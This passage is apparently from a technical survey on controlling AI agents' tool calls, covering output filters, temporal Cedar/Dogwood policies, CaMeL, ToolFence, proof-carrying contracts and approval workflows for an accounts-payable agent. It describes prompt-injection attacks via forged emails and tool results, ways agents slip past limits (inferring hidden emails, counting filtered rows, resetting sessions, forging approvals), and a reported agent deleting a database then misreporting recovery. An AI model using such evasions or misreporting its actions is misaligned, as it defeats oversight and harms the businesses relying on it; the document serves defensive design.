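The tasks were chosen to trigger the policy, so the fall in fulfilled tasks from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent does not mean that the boundary blocks nearly a fifth of legitimate work. The boundary should leave the calls unchanged in only five tasks, alter the request or response in 54, refuse the call in ten and hold it for an outside decision in two.

With the boundary, agents fulfilled 90.0 per cent of the five unchanged tasks, 71.7 per cent of the 54 altered ones and none of the other twelve. The judge counted a refused task as unfulfilled even when the refusal was correct. The twelve tasks that agents never fulfilled make up 17 per cent of the corpus, so they could account for most of the 18-point fall.

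A boundary's false-denial rate is the share of legitimate calls it refuses. To estimate this rate for the accounts-payable agent, the company would need to sample the month's 3,000 invoices, most of which might pass without any change. Five tasks are far too few to show whether a boundary meets Bhattarai and Vu's target of blocking fewer than 5 per cent of legitimate actions.

### Checking what goes out instead

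A company could let the agent read freely and check what it writes. Millstone and colleagues tried this with a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which reviewed each message from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could replace it. The trace-failure rate was 58.6 per cent, against zero with the boundary. This is unsurprising, since the reviewer acts only after the agent has read the data and made its changes. The agents also fulfilled fewer tasks, 58.7 per cent against 66.2, because the reviewer sometimes replaced useful answers. The reviewer also needed 930 extra model calls, while the boundary needed none.

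Filters on outgoing data work better when they have a precise target. Li and Xu built software that rewrites tool calls to remove unnecessary personal data. In 307 calls, it reduced exposure by 81 to 92 per cent on their measure without making any call invalid. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) examines research agents that read private documents and then search the web, where their queries can reveal what they have read. With only the private names it had already seen removed from its queries, one trained agent had a leakage rate of 2.0 per cent and solved 57.5 per cent of its tasks. Removing every name reduced leakage to 1.1 per cent, but the agent solved only 52.6 per cent of its tasks.

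Such filters miss details that only hint at private information. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to make routine arrangements for users whose stored records pointed to an illness, a religion or money trouble. In one example, an assistant booking a hotel for a user with diabetes doesn't mention the illness, but it asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, so a colleague who reads the request can guess the illness.

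Huang and colleagues had another model play the recipient and guess the sensitive fact from the assistant's reply. Under privacy instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stated the fact in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The recipient still inferred it in 16 to 25 per cent of cases when allowed three guesses on each of five replies, and in 13 to 21 per cent when allowed one guess per reply. Both ranges exclude cases in which the recipient could have guessed the fact even if the assistant had never seen the sensitive records. Withholding those records would therefore eliminate this leakage by definition, but the assistant could then no longer arrange the refrigerator without being asked.

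### What an agent can still work out

Removing a value from the response does not stop the agent from inferring it. In 1,065 trials with the full boundary, Millstone and colleagues found four answers that contained an exact protected email address, even though it had never entered the agent's context. The agents had combined a visible name with the usual format of the organisation's addresses, sometimes while explaining that they would not disclose the address.

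In another trial, the boundary masked the email field, but the agent could still filter records by it and count the results. It found two matches for "@partner", then one each for "yara" and "singh". This problem predates AI agents; researchers showed in the 1970s that someone could combine permitted statistics from a database to learn about one person in it.

Removing names doesn't make records anonymous. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents the film ratings of 1,000 unnamed Netflix users and a few slightly altered ratings from one of them. With only two of these altered ratings, GPT-5 found the right user 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.0 to 60.2 per cent for an established matching method and 53.3 per cent for Claude 4.5. In a second set of tests, Claude 4.5 linked anonymous records to a named person in 16 of 20 cases when its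 task was an innocent analysis. A privacy instruction reduced this behaviour but made the agents worse at their tasks.

A stronger guarantee, called noninterference, requires that hidden data have no effect on anything the agent can observe. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of a database that differ only in hidden data, written d₁ =_L d₂. For the same sequence of calls, noninterference requires

d₁ =_L d₂ ⟹ Out(d₁) = Out(d₂)

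where Out(d) is everything the agent observes. Suppose Yara Singh's hidden address is yara.singh@partner.example in one version and ys27@partner.example in the other. A customer list without the email field is the same for both. A search for addresses containing "yara" returns one record for the first version and none for the second, so noninterference fails. A log of one run can show that a field was absent, but noninterference is a claim about pairs of runs, so no single log can prove it.

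Noninterference would rule out the leak through row counts, but it would not prevent the four guesses. An agent that builds an address from a visible name will make the same guess whatever the hidden field contains, and the guess is often right. To prevent such guesses, the data owner would have to hide the name or the address format as well.

Millstone and colleagues suggest more direct remedies for the row-count leak but tested none of them. The boundary could reject the agent's filters on hidden fields while still using those fields in its own rules. It could also round counts, refuse results about very small groups and limit the number of related queries.

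Full noninterference would be too strict for most agents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) notes that it would essentially bar an agent that may have read confidential data from calling any tool with publicly visible effects, since even the decision to make the call might depend on that data. The accounts-payable agent couldn't prepare a payment after reading a confidential purchase order. The paper instead uses a weaker standard, explicit secrecy, which stops confidential values from flowing directly into public ones. Those values can still influence which calls the agent makes, so an outsider who sees the sequence of calls may learn something about them.

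The same paper presents FIDES, a system that lets an agent handle some data without observing it. If a tool returns something more confidential or less trustworthy than the current context, FIDES stores it and shows the model only a label such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can pass the label to another tool, and FIDES inserts the contents. If the agent needs information about the contents, it can ask a separate, isolated model a yes-or-no question. The answer reveals at most one bit of information, whereas a free-text answer could contain a whole document.

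### Tools that do not describe their output

To remove a field from a response, the boundary needs a description of the fields the response contains. MCP has let tools provide this in an output schema since June 2025, but *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that only 234 of 1,856 tools (12.6 per cent) did so. All the tools declared an input schema, which MCP requires. A gateway can therefore usually check a call's arguments by name, but it often has no schema for the response.

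The 12.6 per cent may not hold for MCP tools in general. Shi and colleagues took their tools from 100 popular GitHub projects, and the share of tools that include optional information varies widely between samples. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports that safety annotations, which state, for example, whether a tool only reads data, were missing from 58.8 per cent of tools in a random sample of servers and 41.5 per cent in a hand-picked one. Among Shi and colleagues' tools, 82.5 per cent had no annotations.

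Without an output schema, the company can still refuse the tool or mask patterns in its whole response. Reliable limits on fields require a schema, which either the server's developer must declare or the company must write and maintain itself. Millstone and colleagues wrote their schemas by hand for Jira and ServiceNow. Default deny also applies to fields. If the policy lists only the fields that may pass, the manager's note stays hidden even if an accounting software update renames its field.

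## Limits that span many actions: histories, origins of values and proofs

Suppose the accounts-payable agent prepares five payments of 4,500 euros in one afternoon. Each is under the 5,000-euro limit, so a gateway that checks calls one at a time allows them all. But the fifth payment brings the total from 18,000 to 22,500 euros, which is above the daily limit of 20,000, and the gateway can't detect this from the fifth call alone.

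Account numbers raise a similar problem. The digits in a payment call look the same whether the agent copied them from the supplier register or from a forger's email. To catch either mistake, the gateway needs information from outside the call. It can keep a history of events, track where values came from, or make the agent prove that a call is safe.

### Rules about earlier events

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood translates each condition into an ordinary Cedar context field and fills it from the event history before Cedar makes its decision. Existing Cedar policies work unchanged.

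AgentCore records up to three kinds of event for each tool call: a request when the policies authorise the call, a response when the tool completes it, and an error when the policies deny it or the tool fails. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a sample rule for a cumulative budget. Adapted to the supplier contract, with amounts in cents, it looks like this:

```
forbid (
  principal == AgentCore::OAuthUser::"ap-agent",
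  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payables___prepare_payment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"payables"
)
when temporal {
  exists (total: Long).
  (sum cents for (cents: Long), (p: Timepoint).
    where (formerly within 24h
      (AgentCore::Action::"Payables___prepare_payment"::request{
         eventResource: resource,
         input.amountCents: cents
       } && tp(p)))
  ) == total && total > 2000000
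};
```

| Part of the rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| `forbid ( … )` | Applies the rule to this agent when it prepares a payment through this gateway |
| `when temporal` | Opens a condition on recorded events |
| `exists (total: Long)` | Introduces a whole number called `total` |
| `sum cents for …` | Adds up the amounts of all matching events |
| `formerly within 24h` | Limits the events to the last 24 hours |
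| `…prepare_payment"::request` | Selects authorised requests to prepare a payment, including the current one |
| `eventResource: resource` | Limits them to requests through the same gateway |
| `input.amountCents: cents` | Takes the amount from each request |
| `tp(p)` | Attaches a point in time to each request, presumably so that two equal payments count separately |
| `total > 2000000` | Applies the ban if the sum exceeds 20,000 euros |

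The first four payments pass and the fifth fails. The gateway records the fifth as an error, not a request, so its 4,500 euros don't count towards later totals, and the agent can still prepare a payment of 2,000. Drafts that somebody later rejects still count, as the contract requires. AWS's sample uses `>=` where this rule has `>`, so it would refuse a payment that brought the total to exactly 20,000.

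The 24-hour window also closes the midnight gap in the contract's calendar-day limit, because payments prepared yesterday evening still count this morning. InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add windows tied to clock time. AgentCore doesn't allow windows longer than 24 hours, so this kind of rule can't express a monthly budget. It can't fully enforce the 5,000-euro limit per invoice either. A rule that adds up payments with the same invoice number would stop the agent from splitting a 9,000-euro invoice into two payments in one afternoon, but the agent could prepare the second payment two days later.

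Dogwood can also make one action a prerequisite for another. A rule could allow the agent to prepare a payment only if it has read the purchase order within the last hour. The operator `since` can add the requirement that no payment has been completed since the last reading, so each reading permits one payment. The same pattern can make an approval valid for a single release. A rule can also use the history to ban an action, such as messaging outsiders after the agent has read confidential data, which addresses the combination Willison warns about.

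### What a history costs

A rule about past actions is only as reliable as the record of those actions. InfoQ's requirements for the event log include trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between customers. The log also holds sensitive data from the arguments of past calls, so the company has to decide how long to keep it. AWS intends the open-source interpreter only for exploring and testing the language.

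In AgentCore, the program calling the gateway can also reset a running total by starting a new session. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that this program chooses the session's identifier and that each session has its own history, which starts empty. AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls in a session is "not a security control against a determined caller", and the same applies to limits on sums. A hijacked model can't start a new session if the program around it controls the identifier, but an agent that writes and runs its own code may be able to.

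The total can also be wrong without an attacker. Two sessions running at the same time can each prepare 20,000 euros' worth of payments. AgentCore also ends all active temporal sessions when an engineer adds or changes a temporal policy, so an edit during the day lets the agent prepare up to another 20,000 euros' worth. To enforce the daily limit, the company needs a total that covers all sessions, which is simplest to keep in the payment system.

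A limit on total spending can also fail when calls run in parallel. In a trace that InfoQ takes from AWS, an agent with a limit of $5,000 sends three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up responses, all three pass, because none has finished when the gateway checks them and the sum is still zero. Changing one word in the policy makes it add up requests instead, and the third transfer then fails.

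Some rules should match responses instead of requests. If a rule that forbids a transfer within a minute of the previous one matched requests, it would also match the request under review, and the agent could never make a transfer. AWS therefore uses responses for such rules. But a response reaches the log shortly after the call completes, so an agent that looks something up and immediately acts on it may be refused because the response isn't in the log yet. AWS advises waiting until the log contains it.

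Evaluation time can grow with the length of the log. AgentCore allows at most three temporal operators in a policy and 25 temporal policies in an engine, which presumably helps limit the delay.

The last drawback is that Cedar's formal analysis tools don't support temporal conditions, which is the reason AWS gives for making Dogwood a separate language. A company can keep part of the benefit of formal analysis by using temporal conditions only in forbid policies. These can only reduce what the plain Cedar policies allow, so an analysis of the plain policies still gives a reliable upper limit on what the agent may do.

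### Where a value came from

The forged bank details call for a rule about the origin of a value. AWS has a sample for this too, which permits a transfer only to an account that a lookup returned earlier in the session. For a payment tool that takes an account number, the condition would be:

```
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"Payables___get_supplier"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
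      output.account: context.input.account
    }
}
```

The account number in the payment call must match one that the supplier register returned within the last hour. An account number that appears only in an email fails this test, however convincing the email is.

But the rule accepts any supplier's account that the agent has looked up within the hour, so the rule must also link the invoice to its supplier. The payment tool could avoid this problem by finding the account itself, but a bank's ready-made transfer tool may require an account number.

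Histories are harder to use when several agents work together. Suppose the supplier-records agent reads the forger's email and sends the new account number to the accounts-payable agent. The second agent's history shows only a message from the first agent. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) addresses this by recording events as a graph whose links show which messages and tool results led to which calls. A rule can then trace the account number back through both agents to the email.

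CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, attaches permissions to values. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program for the task. A second, isolated model processes the untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. For example, if an account number's tag shows that it came from an email, a rule on the payment tool can reject it.

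Tags have two advantages over comparing values. A long account number is unlikely to match by chance, but an amount of 100 euros could appear in many documents, and a tag, unlike a comparison, shows which one it came from. Tags also survive calculation. If the program deducts a credit note from an invoice, the result keeps the tags of both amounts, even though it may not appear in either document.

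### ToolFence: permission for particular arguments

CaMeL replaces the agent's normal way of working with a program and an interpreter. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, keep the usual cycle of tool calls and check where the arguments came from. Before the agent starts, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. It receives only the request and reviewed descriptions of the tools, so a malicious invoice can't influence it. Each permission has the form

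γ = (tool, op, ef, r, E, κ, {pᵢ ↦ βᵢ})

Here op is the operation, ef its effect (such as reading or moving money), r whether the permission is reusable, E the evidence it depends on, and κ the number of calls it covers. Each parameter pᵢ has a binding βᵢ, which limits where its value may come from:

| Binding | Requirement | Example for the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attested | The value equals one in the user's request or in a trusted record fixed beforehand | The invoice number, 2207 |
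| Derived | The value appears in a named field that a named tool returned in this session | The account number, from the supplier register |
| Free | The agent may choose the value | An internal note on the draft |

Free parameters can still carry stolen data, so the payment reference should not be one of them.

A monitor then checks each call with ordinary code. Li and colleagues model it as a Petri net, a diagram in which a step can happen only when the tokens it needs are in the right places. Some tokens represent permissions, and another shows which stage the job has reached. Tool results go to a separate place, where they can supply a value but can never create a permission. A call c may run under permission γ in the current state μ if

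g(c, γ, μ) = StageOK ∧ ToolEffectOK ∧ BindOK ∧ (κ_free > 0)

This means the job is at the right stage, the tool and its effect match, every argument satisfies its binding, and at least one use remains. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay, and a malicious tool result contains an instruction to pay Mallory instead. The tool and amount are the same, but the recipient fails the BindOK check.

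The monitor reserves a use before the call runs, so two parallel calls can't both rely on the last one. If the payment succeeds, the monitor marks the use as consumed, and if it definitely failed, the monitor releases it. If the outcome is unknown, perhaps because the payment system timed out, the use stays reserved until the outcome is clear. This prevents the agent from repeating a payment that may already have gone through.

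The original list sometimes omits a step that the task needs. An isolated model can then grant a new permission. It receives the user's request and the kind of permission the agent needs, including where each value must come from, but not the values themselves. If the model grants the permission, the agent must propose the call again, and the monitor checks the arguments as usual.

### What the ToolFence tests found

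Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four collections of attacks. AgentDojo puts malicious instructions in the data that tools return, and the version of ASB they used also plants them in the agent's long-term memory. MCPTox hides them in tool descriptions. AgentLAB spreads an attack across several records, so that the harmful step looks like a natural part of the task. The table shows the results for the model Qwen3-max, and each cell gives the percentage without a defence, then with CaMeL, then with ToolFence.

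| Test | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2 / 0 / 0 | 55.2 / 45.2 / 62.1 | 66.3 / 43.1 / 64.3 |
| ASB | 40.2 / 10.4 / 4.2 | 46.3 / 41.2 / 48.4 | 71.5 / 45.3 / 67.2 |
| MCPTox | 38.1 / 12.3 / 6.1 | 43.4 / 38.1 / 56.2 | 67.2 / 44.4 / 65.4 |
| AgentLAB | 76.3 / 35.2 / 29.4 | 35.1 / 32.3 / 50.3 | 62.4 / 40.1 / 61.1 |

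ToolFence let through no more attacks than CaMeL in any of these tests and reduced the agent's useful work far less. It was also faster. In 200 AgentDojo cases, the average task took 6.3 seconds without a defence, 10.3 with ToolFence and 81.7 with CaMeL.

Li and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and tested each version on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B. Removing the checks on arguments raised the share of successful attacks from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent, which shows that a list of permitted tools achieves little alone. Without the option to grant new permissions, attacks succeeded about as often as before, but agents under attack completed only 35.8 per cent of their tasks, compared with 44.3 per cent under the full system.

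A separate test used 285 unauthorised proposals and 227 legitimate ones. Checking only the tool let through 89.1 per cent of the unauthorised proposals. Adding checks on the source of each value, the stage of the job and the number of uses reduced this to 1.75 per cent, or five proposals, without blocking any legitimate ones. Most of the reduction came from the checks on stage and number of uses, partly because Li and colleagues had deliberately added calls at the wrong stage and calls that reused a used-up permission.

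All five proposals that got through came from one task, in which the user's own request listed the attacker's account as a new landlord's. The account number therefore had the origin that the rule required. The accounts-payable agent would have the same problem if a forger persuaded a clerk to change the supplier register, because the forged number would then come from the required source.

The AgentLAB results are more worrying, because ToolFence still let through 29.4 per cent of attacks on Qwen3-max and 38.3 per cent on Llama 3.3 70B. When an attacker spreads instructions over several records, the harmful action can look like a necessary step, and the model that reviews new permissions may approve it. The operator of a payment agent with a narrow job could avoid this by having a person write the permissions in advance and turning off automatic grants. The agent would then have to stop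 whenever it needed a permission it didn't have.

The low rates elsewhere may also understate the risk. The tested models, which included GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 3 27B, are now old. The attacks came from fixed templates and existing collections, so an attacker who studied ToolFence might succeed more often.

### A proof with every call

With Dogwood and ToolFence, somebody still has to work out in advance which calls are safe. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives that work to the agent. The contract states conditions that must always hold, and the agent attaches to each call a formal proof that the call will not break them. Software called the Airlock determines what the agent has to prove, has a small program check the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is valid. This is practical because a proof is usually much easier to check than to find.

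Their main example is a travel contract. A family hires a travel agency's agent to book hotels for three nights and obtain a visa. It may commit up to 2,000 euros, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a rating of at least 7. If x stands for the records of the task, these clauses become

B(x) ⟺ x.spent ≤ 2000 ∧ x.discl ⊆ {consulate} ∧ ∀(h, n, m) ∈ x.booked: x.rating(h) ≥ 7

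The set x.discl contains everyone who has received the passport, and (h, n, m) stands for a hotel, a night and an amount. The agency earns its fee when the agent reaches the goal:

Goal(x) ⟺ (∀n ∈ {1, 2, 3} ∃h, m: (h, n, m) ∈ x.booked) ∧ x.visa = granted

The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee, which is separate from the travel budget. A model with a fixed prompt, agreed by both sides, rates the hotels from photos and reviews. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock returns the fee to the family.

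The agent in the example is not entirely honest, because the agency earns a commission from the Hotel Belvedere. The agent also reads an email with a false address for the visa office. The table leaves out the bookings for the second and third nights.

| Proposed call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book the Belvedere for 260 euros | Rejected | The hotel has no recorded rating |
| Rate the Belvedere | Runs, rating 5 | The clauses still hold |
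| Rate it again | Runs, rating 5 | The first rating stands |
| Rate the Hotel Aurora | Runs, rating 8 | The clauses still hold |
| Book the Aurora for 900 euros | Runs | The rating is high enough and the total is 900 euros |
| Send the passport to the address in the email | Rejected | Only the consulate may receive it |
| Collect the fee | Rejected | The visa is still pending |
| Send the passport to the consulate | Runs, visa granted | The consulate is an approved recipient |
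| Collect the fee | Runs, 300 euros paid | The goal is met |

The Airlock rejects these calls without having to detect the conflict of interest or the prompt injection, because the statements the agent would have to prove are false.

### What the agent has to prove

Each tool has a model that describes its possible effects. D(i, s, s′) means that, according to this model, a call with input i that starts in state s may pass through state s′. C(s) means that s satisfies the contract, and View(s) is the part of s that the agent can see. If the agent currently sees v, it must prove the following for every state s of the running contract with View(s) = v and C(s):

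(∃s′: D(i, s, s′)) ∧ (∀s′: D(i, s, s′) ⟹ C(s′))

The second half requires every state that the call may pass through or end in to satisfy the contract. The first half is needed because a statement about all possible outcomes is automatically true when there are none, so without it the agent could make any call that the tool's model doesn't cover. The proof also has to hold for every possible value of whatever the agent can't see.

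For the Aurora, this is simple arithmetic. The booking amount includes all fees, so spending can't exceed 900 euros, which is below the 2,000 limit. A second night at the same price brings the total to 1,800. A third would bring it to 2,700, so no valid proof exists, and the agent has to find a well-rated hotel for 200 euros or less. The clauses would not have made it plan ahead. If it can't find such a hotel, the family gets its 300 euros back after 30 days but may be left with two nights of a three-night trip.

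The situation can change while the agent is writing its proof, so the Airlock regularly performs a control step in which it reads the current state and ends the contract if the deadline is near. The agent specifies how many control steps may pass before its call runs, and its proof must cover every change possible in that time. If the proof comes too late, the request lapses. The Airlock also runs calls one after another, so three transfers requested at the same time can't together exceed the budget, as they can under a badly written Dogwood rule.

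### How this differs from a list of permissions

Ordinary rules could handle most of the travel contract. Dogwood can add up the bookings, fix the recipient of the passport and require a recorded rating before a booking. Proofs become more useful when the outcome of a call is uncertain. Suppose the agent has committed 1,900 euros and wants a room for 90, but the booking service may add a fee of up to 20. A rule that adds up the stated prices gives 1,990 and allows the booking. A proof has to cover the case in which the total is 2,010, which is over the limit, so it fails. Whoever writes the rule could allow for the fee, but would have to think of it. With proofs, the fee only has to be in the description of the booking tool to be counted in every contract that uses the tool.

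A policy engine also has to work out the answer itself, so its rules must be simple enough to decide on the spot. The Airlock only checks an argument that the agent supplies, so a clause can be any precise statement, even of a kind that no general method could always decide. Ciliberto and colleagues also prove that the requirement is no stricter than necessary, given the tool models and what the agent can see. The agent may choose any amounts and any order of bookings that keep the contract.

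Another difference is that the Airlock starts the payment without asking the family again once the agent proves that the three nights are booked and the visa has been granted. This prevents the family from refusing to pay for finished work and the agency from collecting early.

### Seven assumptions

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every moment of a running contract, even if the agent is malicious. The proof that this protects the family in the real world rests on seven assumptions, none of which requires the agent to behave well.

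| Assumption | What it means for the travel contract |
|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs |
| Coverage | The tool models include everything the tools can do, so a booking never costs more than its stated amount |
| Initialisation and control | The contract starts in a permitted state, and the Airlock's own control steps never break a clause |
| Execution integrity | The call that runs is the one whose proof passed |
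| Fidelity | The records of spending, bookings and passport recipients match what really happened |
| Adequacy | The clauses and the goal express what the family wants |
| Isolation | The agent can't reach the passport or the booking services except through the Airlock |

The first and fourth concern fairly small pieces of software that experts can inspect once and reuse. Coverage and fidelity are harder because they depend on hotels, banks and other outside services. If a hotel charges an extra fee after promising not to, the family can pay more than 2,000 euros even if every proof is valid. Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules, such as one for payments, that include tool models and list the conditions an outside service must meet. They also suggest recording who is responsible for each condition.

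Adequacy is a matter of judgement. The goal requires a hotel on each of three nights but doesn't specify where, so the agency could collect its fee after booking hotels in three different countries. Ciliberto and colleagues give a similar example, in which a contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. They suggest that a model could draft the clauses and then look for outcomes that satisfy them but would surprise the parties. Zhou and colleagues found low success rates for Cedar policies, which suggests caution here. A faulty proof only leads to a rejected call, but the Airlock will enforce a faulty contract as written.

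The hotel ratings are another weak point, because the contract treats the rating model's answer as true and a hotel could write its description to influence that model. Recording the first answer stops the agent from asking again until it gets a more favourable one, but it also preserves that answer if it is wrong.

### What has been tested

Ciliberto and colleagues wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments, and published them with the code. This makes errors in the mathematics less likely, but it can't show whether agents can work under such contracts. The travel session is an illustration with simplified proofs, and the formal results cover only one agent under one contract.

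They leave evaluating practical use to future work, which would have to measure how often agents find proofs in time, how much useful work they complete and what the whole arrangement costs, including writing the contract. The proofs should be routine for a budget or a fixed list of recipients. More complicated clauses may leave an agent unable to justify a safe call, and there are no figures yet on how often that would happen.

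## Separating drafting from finalising

The accounts-payable agent would not have to prove that a payment is safe if it could not make one. Its contract lets it prepare payments but not release them, and so far only a gateway rule enforces that limit. A stronger arrangement lets the agent write only to a staging area, which holds proposed actions without executing them. A separate program, the release service, carries out the approved actions with a credential that the agent never holds. Even if a gateway rule is too loose, the accounting system will still reject a release from the agent.

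PromptQL's *How to Make an AI Wait for Human Approval Before Acting* (2026), a guide from a company that sells such a product, describes the basic version. The agent gets a function such as `propose_ticket`, which adds an entry marked "pending" to a queue, instead of access to the ticketing system. A person approves or denies the entry, and a process outside the agent makes the real call only after approval. Each entry is a held action, a fully specified call that software stores but does not run until an outside decision arrives.

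### From draft to payment

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on controlling agents that run unattended, sets out the sequence in more detail. In this scheme an approval covers one exact effect in one exact situation, so nobody can approve something as loose as "pay the paper supplier". For the 4,200 euros due on invoice 2207, the steps look like this:

1. Prepare. The agent submits the invoice number and amount. The payment tool looks up the supplier's account in the register and stores a complete record of the proposed payment.
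2. Validate. Code checks that the record is well formed, that the invoice and supplier exist, and that the contract permits this draft.
3. Approve. A clerk sees the stored record and approves it.
4. Verify unchanged. Just before paying, the release service checks that neither the record nor the circumstances have changed.
5. Execute once. The service sends the payment to the bank.
6. Record. The service stores a receipt that links the payment to the approval.

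The stored record might contain the following:

```
{
  "operation": "release_payment",
  "draft_id": "D-5518",
  "invoice_id": "2207",
  "amount_cents": 420000,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "supplier_id": "S-118",
  "account": "DE89370400440532013000",
  "reference": "Invoice 2207",
  "preconditions": {
    "invoice_status": "open",
    "supplier_account_unchanged": true
  }
}
```

A digest ties the approval to these exact values. If r is the record, the software computes

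d = H(C(r))

Here C puts the record into a standard form, as Faramesh does with proposals, and H is a hash function like the one in Mandato's log. Changing the amount to 480,000 cents, or changing a single digit of the account number, gives a different digest. UCP, an online shopping protocol, requires the published standard RFC 8785 for the standard form.

The approval is then a small record of its own:

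a = (d, approver, issued, expires, nonce)

The nonce is a random value that the release service accepts only once. The service pays only if all four of these conditions hold:

now < expires ∧ H(C(r_now)) = d ∧ Pre(s_now) ∧ nonce ∉ Used

Here, r_now is the record at the moment of release, and Pre(s_now) means that the preconditions hold in the company's systems at that moment. In UT Austin's sample code, an approval expires after 15 minutes. That is short, but the clerk has already decided and the service takes only seconds.

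All this protects the clerk only if her screen shows the stored record. If it shows a summary the agent wrote, she may read "4,200 euros to the paper supplier" and approve a record with a different account number.

The receipt lists the digest, the approver, the preconditions that the service rechecked and the bank's transaction number, so that somebody can compare the receipt with the bank statement. In the UT Austin lecture, the agent's report does not count as evidence that an action happened. The lecture cites a case from July 2025 in which an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a live database and then told its user that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked.

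### Five conditions for resuming a held call

Holding a call is easy, since the software only has to do nothing. Resuming it correctly is harder. Millstone and colleagues state what a system like their tool boundary, OBPE, must guarantee if it later runs an approved call:

| Condition | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| A complete, fixed snapshot of the call | The clerk approves one payment and the service makes another |
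| An authenticated approver whom the policy authorises | The agent, or a colleague without the right to do so, approves the draft |
| A trusted deadline | An old draft runs after circumstances have changed |
| Protection against replay | Somebody uses one approval for two payments |
| No duplicate dispatch | The service itself pays twice after an error |

The snapshot condition matters when a supplier's bank details change after approval. If the record held only the supplier's number and the release service looked up the account when it paid, the digest would still match, but the money would go to an account the clerk never saw. With the account number in the record, the money can only go to the account she approved. That account may since have been closed, and the digest would still match because the record has not changed. The precondition check therefore compares the stored account with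 the register. If they differ, the service should stop and have a new draft prepared, since nobody has approved a payment to the new account.

As with ToolFence, none of this helps if a forger has already changed the register.

An approver's identity has to come from a sign-in that the agent can't imitate. Millstone and colleagues also require the decision to travel over a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge. If the clerk approves by replying to an email and the agent can write to the same mailbox, the agent may be able to write her reply itself. Her approval can't override a denial by the data owner or change the call. If she thinks the amount should be 4,100 euros, she has to reject the draft and approve a corrected one.

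A late approval should fail. If a draft is valid until Friday at five and the clerk clicks "approve" on Monday, a colleague may already have paid the invoice by hand, so the agent has to prepare the payment again and the tool has to check whether the invoice is still open. UT Austin adds that software must never treat an unavailable approver as one who agreed. If an approval arrives in the same second as the deadline, the store has to let exactly one of the two events change the entry from "pending". Otherwise, one part of the system may report the draft as expired while another pays it.

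Retries are the most likely source of a double payment. Suppose the release service sends the 4,200 euros and the bank makes the transfer, but the reply gets lost. The service can't distinguish this from a payment that never reached the bank. If every attempt carries the same identifier, such as "D-5518", the bank can return the first result, as the request system does in Emily's example. If the bank doesn't support such identifiers, the service has to check the account for the transfer before trying again, and leave unclear cases to a person. The service should also mark the approval as used before it contacts the bank. If it crashes between these two steps, the supplier has to wait for the money, but a late payment is easier to correct than a double one.

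OBPE's published experiment did not test any of this, because the released prototype stores a held call and never runs it. The stored copy leaves out query parameters, headers and data that the boundary fetched beforehand, so an approval would not cover a recipient named in one of them. The prototype also keeps pending calls valid when the policy changes, so lowering a payment limit would not affect drafts already in the queue. Millstone and colleagues say that their production system ties each decision to the request's digest, the approver and the policy version, but they publish no results for it. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that a held call does not run, but there is no evidence yet that an approved call runs correctly and only once.

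### Maker, checker and the Clark-Wilson model

Banks have long divided payments this way. One employee, the maker, enters a transfer, and another, the checker, releases it. The bank's software prevents the same person from doing both for one transfer. The checker may catch an amount the maker mistyped, and a dishonest maker needs an accomplice to get a fraudulent transfer released.

David Clark and David Wilson turned such bookkeeping practice into a model for computer systems in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military systems mainly protect secrets, whereas companies mainly need to prevent fraud and error in their records. Their main example of separated duties resembles the accounts-payable agent's job. To buy something, a company approves an order, records the delivery, records the invoice and authorises the payment. If one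 person can do all four steps, she can order from a company that doesn't exist and pay it for goods that never arrive.

| Clark and Wilson's term | Meaning | For the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained data item | Data whose correctness the system must protect | Payment records and the supplier register |
| Unconstrained data item | Data that the system has not yet checked | An invoice, or the agent's proposal |
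| Transformation procedure | A certified program, the only permitted way to change constrained data | "Prepare payment" and "release payment" |
| Integrity verification procedure | A check that the records are consistent and match reality | Comparing payments with the bank statement |

The model grants access in triples of a user, a procedure and the data that the procedure may touch. The agent would get (agent, prepare payment, drafts) and the clerk (clerk, release payment, drafts and payments). A procedure that receives unconstrained data must either turn it into a valid record or reject it. That rule suits a language model's output because it applies whether the author of the data was honest, mistaken or hijacked. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it, so the developer of the release service should not be able to release payments.

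The protection depends on the maker and checker not making the same mistakes. Two clerks may notice different things, but the same line in an invoice can mislead two copies of one model. Replacing the checker with a second agent may therefore remove most of the protection, even though a second check still takes place.

### Pull requests: what GitHub allows its coding agent

Programmers adopted a similar division for code. A pull request serves as the draft, proposing to merge changes from one branch, a separate line of work, into another. The merge finalises the changes. If the destination branch is protected, the server blocks the merge until certain conditions are met, such as approval by a second person.

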